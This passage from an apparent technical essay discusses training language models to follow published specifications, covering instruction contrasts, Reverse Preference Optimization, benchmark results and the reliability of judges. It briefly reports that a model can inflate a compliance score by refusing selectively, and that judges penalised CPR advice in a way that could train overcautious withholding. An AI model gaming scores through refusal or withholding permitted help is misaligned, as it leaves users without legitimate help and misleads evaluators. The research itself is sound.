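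Real specifications overlap a good deal. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did. They did badly on one clause, which asks for refusals of about a sentence with no preaching, because their refusals were often long and somewhat judgemental. A model's refusal style would therefore be a better clue to which company's document it was trained on than its general good behaviour. A loss that rewards recognition would concentrate training on such distinctive clauses, even when the shared clauses matter more.

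Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found something similar when they tested eight models against OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. After adjusting for the difference in difficulty between the documents, they could not distinguish the models' advantage on their own developer's document from zero. Their work also shows that a single answer is often not enough to judge compliance with a clause. A panel of three language models classified 68% of the rules in these two documents as ones an assistant could obey or break within a single response or tool call. Correcting for the panel's errors raised this to 82%. For the remaining rules, a single answer can't serve as the fixed output in an instruction contrast.

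### Prohibitions and announcements

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the company's rules into hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and defaults, which they can. It describes the hard rules as "mostly prohibitive". Prohibitions are hard to teach with a loss based on recognising the instruction, because most answers that obey a prohibition look just like answers from a model that wasn't given it.

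Suppose a shop's chatbot is given either instruction F, which forbids naming rival products, or N, which is the same without the ban. The percentages below are invented. "Guided" again means strength 1.

| Answer | Under F | Under N | Posterior of F | Under F, guided | Under N, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, names no rival | 90 | 90 | 1/2 | 82 | 82 |
| Announces that it can't discuss rivals | 10 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
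| Names a rival | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The shop probably wants the ordinary answer, but that answer becomes less likely under both instructions. The model states the rule nearly twice as often under F without following it any better. It also names rivals nearly twice as often under N, only because F forbids it.

Recognising the instruction does help when the model sometimes breaks the rule and a violation is good evidence that the rule is absent. If the model makes no announcements and names a rival 2% of the time under F and 10% of the time under N, guidance reduces violations under F to about 0.65%. But it also makes the model behave oddly under N, where the ban doesn't apply, by raising the share of answers that name a rival to 16%.

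An answer that reveals its specification can even violate it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer gives the plan, while the violating answer first raises the ethics of selling tobacco. The violating answer makes it much easier to guess that the model has instructions about ethics.

A more extreme case can be built from a test prompt in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). A developer's message makes the model "HaikuBot", which must answer every message with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user then asks for three haikus to choose from. A reply that begins "As HaikuBot, I may only write one haiku" and then supplies three would violate the instruction, even though the instruction could be identified from the reply almost with certainty.

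### Using instructions that the output really violates

These problems depend on the negative instruction, so a better choice of negatives avoids many of them. In the opening example, the designer can contrast S with L, an instruction that demands a long answer, instead of with U. A short answer violates L, so the designer wants to lower its probability under L. Editing captions tries to achieve the same thing, although TPO includes no check that the edited caption is false of the picture.

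Checking for violations also changes what the generator learns. The theory of noise contrastive estimation requires negatives that cover every instruction, including ones that the output satisfies. Without the satisfied ones, the loss never compares S with U on a short answer. It only lowers the scores of violated instructions, without limit in the ideal case. U can keep its equal mix of short and long answers, since it is compared only with S on long answers and with L on short ones. The implicit classifier then sorts instructions into satisfied and violated instead of estimating $p(c|x)$, which I think is a good trade for following a specification.

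The checking needs a judge. *Eeyore* (2025), which trains language models to play a depressed client, uses GPT-4o to score how well answers follow the client's psychological profile. It modifies the profile, generates an answer from the modified version, and uses that as the rejected answer under the original profile. A second requirement keeps the rejected answer plausible under the original prompt. This method contrasts outputs, but a designer could apply the same check to two profiles for one answer.

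Contrasting one clause at a time also helps, because the designer can choose conversations in which that clause matters. OpenAI's test suite already targets clauses individually, with 596 prompts for 225 clauses. Training on the tests themselves would be a poor idea, but the designer could write training prompts the same way. The drawback is that much of a specification concerns conflicts between clauses. The HaikuBot prompt is hard only because the developer and the user want different things, so switching off either instruction removes the difficulty.

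Contrasting outputs is the remaining safeguard. If a judge ranks two answers to the same instruction by compliance, the short answer ranks above the long one under S, and the two tie under U. Training on these rankings therefore doesn't push answers under U to be longer. The Model Spec's examples usually take this form, pairing one prompt with a compliant response and a violating one.

### Rewriting the constraints to fit the answer

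Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, combine several of these ideas to teach models to follow system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that contain many constraints. When they sampled five answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a perfect one 59% of the time with fewer than five constraints, but only 23% of the time with five or more. Without a perfect answer, a preference pair can teach the wrong lesson, because the preferred answer may break a constraint that the rejected one satisfies.

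Their method, Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO), changes the instruction until the answer is perfect:

1. Sample several answers to a system prompt and a user's message.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini whether each answer satisfies each constraint.
3. Pick two answers that differ on at least one constraint. For one of them, reverse every constraint that it broke.
4. Train the model to prefer this answer to the other one under the rewritten prompt.
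5. Do the same with the roles of the two answers exchanged.

For example, let the prompt ask for fewer than 200 words, a question at the end, and no prices. Answer $x_1$ is too long but ends with a question. Answer $x_2$ is short but doesn't. Neither mentions prices. The rewritten prompt $c_1$ asks for at least 200 words, a question at the end and no prices, and $c_2$ asks for fewer than 200 words, no question at the end and no prices. Each answer now satisfies its own prompt completely and breaks two constraints of the other. The loss for the first pair is

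$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(x_1,c_1)-h(x_2,c_1)]-\gamma g\big),$$

where $g$ is the number of constraints on which the answers differ, here 2, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The extra term asks for a wider gap when the answers differ more.

Each pair contrasts two outputs, but the two pairs together initially produce the same update as two instruction contrasts, as the image-editing pairs in *VIBE* do. If the judge and the reversals are correct, each answer violates the prompt it is contrasted with. IOPO, the two-way method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't guarantee this.

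The table gives average scores on two multi-turn benchmarks. SysBench tests how well a model follows system prompts like those in the training data, and Multi-IF tests how well it follows program-checkable constraints in three-turn conversations.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SysBench | 52.1 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-IF | 66.6 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
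| Llama-3.1-70B | SysBench | 63.9 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Multi-IF | 75.6 | 75.9 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SysBench | 53.6 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Multi-IF | 63.2 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | SysBench | 66.6 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Multi-IF | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 78.4 |

RPO did best in every row. On Multi-IF, DPO barely improved on the untrained models, while RPO gained about three points. The trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched GPT-4o on SysBench and beat it on Multi-IF, 78.2 to 76.3.

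RPO makes more training pairs from the same answers, which could have explained its lead. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the methods on the smaller Llama model with 5,000 pairs each. With RPO, 70.9% of answers satisfied every constraint, compared with 66.7% with DPO, and giving DPO four times as many pairs didn't help it. Without the extra term $\gamma g$, RPO still scored 65.5 on SysBench, three points above DPO, so that term isn't the main cause either. Most of the gain seems to come from the rewritten prompts.

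The KTO column is a more demanding comparison than it looks, because Huang and colleagues edited the KTO prompts too, deleting the constraints that a good answer had broken and those that a bad answer had satisfied. On Multi-IF, KTO came within half a point of RPO on the smaller Llama model, but RPO led by about three points or more on the other three models.

### Where reversal stops working

Huang and colleagues' prompt for reversing constraints explicitly addresses the overlap between S and U. If the original is "forbidden to mention Van Gogh", the prompt rules out "can mention Van Gogh" as its opposite, because an answer can't break a permission, and requires "must mention Van Gogh" instead. This makes the labels clean, but it also means that reversal never produces permissions. A model trained this way practises obeying bans and demands, but gets less practice at behaving naturally when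 neither applies, as in most conversations.

Reversed constraints are also sometimes wrong. Huang and colleagues checked 500 of them by hand and found 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but acceptable, and 8.4% unacceptable. The other 2.4% came from constraints with no opposite, such as one saying that the audience is high-school girls. A typical bad reversal turned "must end with an exclamation mark" into "must end with a period", but an answer ending in a question mark breaks both. If errors are independent, a prompt with three reversed constraints has about a 29% chance of containing at least one that is unacceptable or has no opposite.

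Another of their experiments complicates the advice to contrast single clauses. They trained on pairs of answers that differed on one constraint, on two, or on at least three. The one-constraint pairs gave the worst results on both benchmarks. On SysBench, 67.7% of answers satisfied every constraint after training on these pairs, compared with 69.9% after training on pairs that differed on at least three. Huang and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors are responsible. If two answers differ on only one constraint and the judge is wrong about it, the label is wrong, whereas one error among four rarely reverses the comparison. Single-clause contrasts, in theory the cleanest signal, therefore depend more on the judge's accuracy.

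Reversing a hard safety rule such as "never help anyone build a bomb" would produce an instruction to help, and the training would reward the model for obeying it. The model shouldn't learn to follow the reverse of a rule that no user or developer can override. For such rules, it is safer to keep the specification unchanged and compare a refusal with a harmful answer.

### What counts as a violation?

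Reversal suits explicit constraints on length, format or wording, and OpenAI has been moving its specification away from those. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announces a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version also drops much of the detailed style guidance, which contained some of the easiest clauses to check.

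Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects the opposite faults of following instructions "only literally" and privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that the user might regret sending it, but the user decides. It is hard to write a reversed version of this guidance, or a near miss that a judge could reliably tell from the original. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Such examples would also make poor instruction contrasts, because almost any reasonable specification would lead to the same answer.

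Even a precise clause can mislead a judge. Under the version of the Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues used, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. Their judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the clause's wording against its spirit. Training a model on this verdict as a verified violation would teach it to withhold CPR instructions.

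### How closely models follow specifications now

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether each developer's model follows that developer's rules, as judged by another copy of the same model. Anthropic's models passed 82% of the tests, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%, although Google's rules date from 2022 and belonged to an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. These pass rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because they chose questions to produce a mixture of good and bad answers.

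Guo and Wolfe of OpenAI tested the company's models on simple everyday prompts. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, though 596 prompts are too few to tell the last two scores apart. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, which may have raised its score. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute levels too seriously because they didn't weight the clauses by importance. The test also predates the October 2026 Spec and the current models.

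GPT-4o does much worse in Rhodes and Singer's tests, failing 70.7% of the hard constraints that bind it in OpenAI's Model Spec, while two Claude models fail 0.0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's document. The difference from Guo and Wolfe's 72% compliance probably comes largely from what each test counts. Rhodes and Singer's figure covers only hard constraints, and they test each rule with four prompts, the last of which applies adversarial pressure. They also left out 88 rules, nearly all from these two documents, because testing them required asking for prohibited content. Models usually obey such rules, so leaving them out lowers measured compliance.

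The choice of judge also affects the scores. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, from one of the two companies. When Rhodes and Singer regraded the answers with judges from two other companies, the ranking of the models stayed the same, but individual models' scores differed by up to 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale. The main score also leaves out prompts that a model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by refusing selectively. Rhodes and Singer therefore propose a separate measure of over-refusal.

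Huang and colleagues' tests of system prompts show how errors build up over a conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on SysBench, satisfied every constraint in 89.7% of its answers. Its score fell to 74.4% when only the unbroken run of correct answers from the start of each conversation was counted. Single-answer tests can therefore make a model look more dependable than it is in a long conversation.

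We know of no experiment that trains a model on a full published specification by contrasting instructions and measures its compliance with each clause before and after training. SAMI comes closest, but it contrasts short constitutions built from opposite principles. Two versions of the Model Spec agree on nearly everything, so we can infer little about them from success with opposite principles. A useful test would include pairs like S and U, where one instruction only permits what the other requires. It would check whether the answers under S comply and whether the answers under U are longer than needed.
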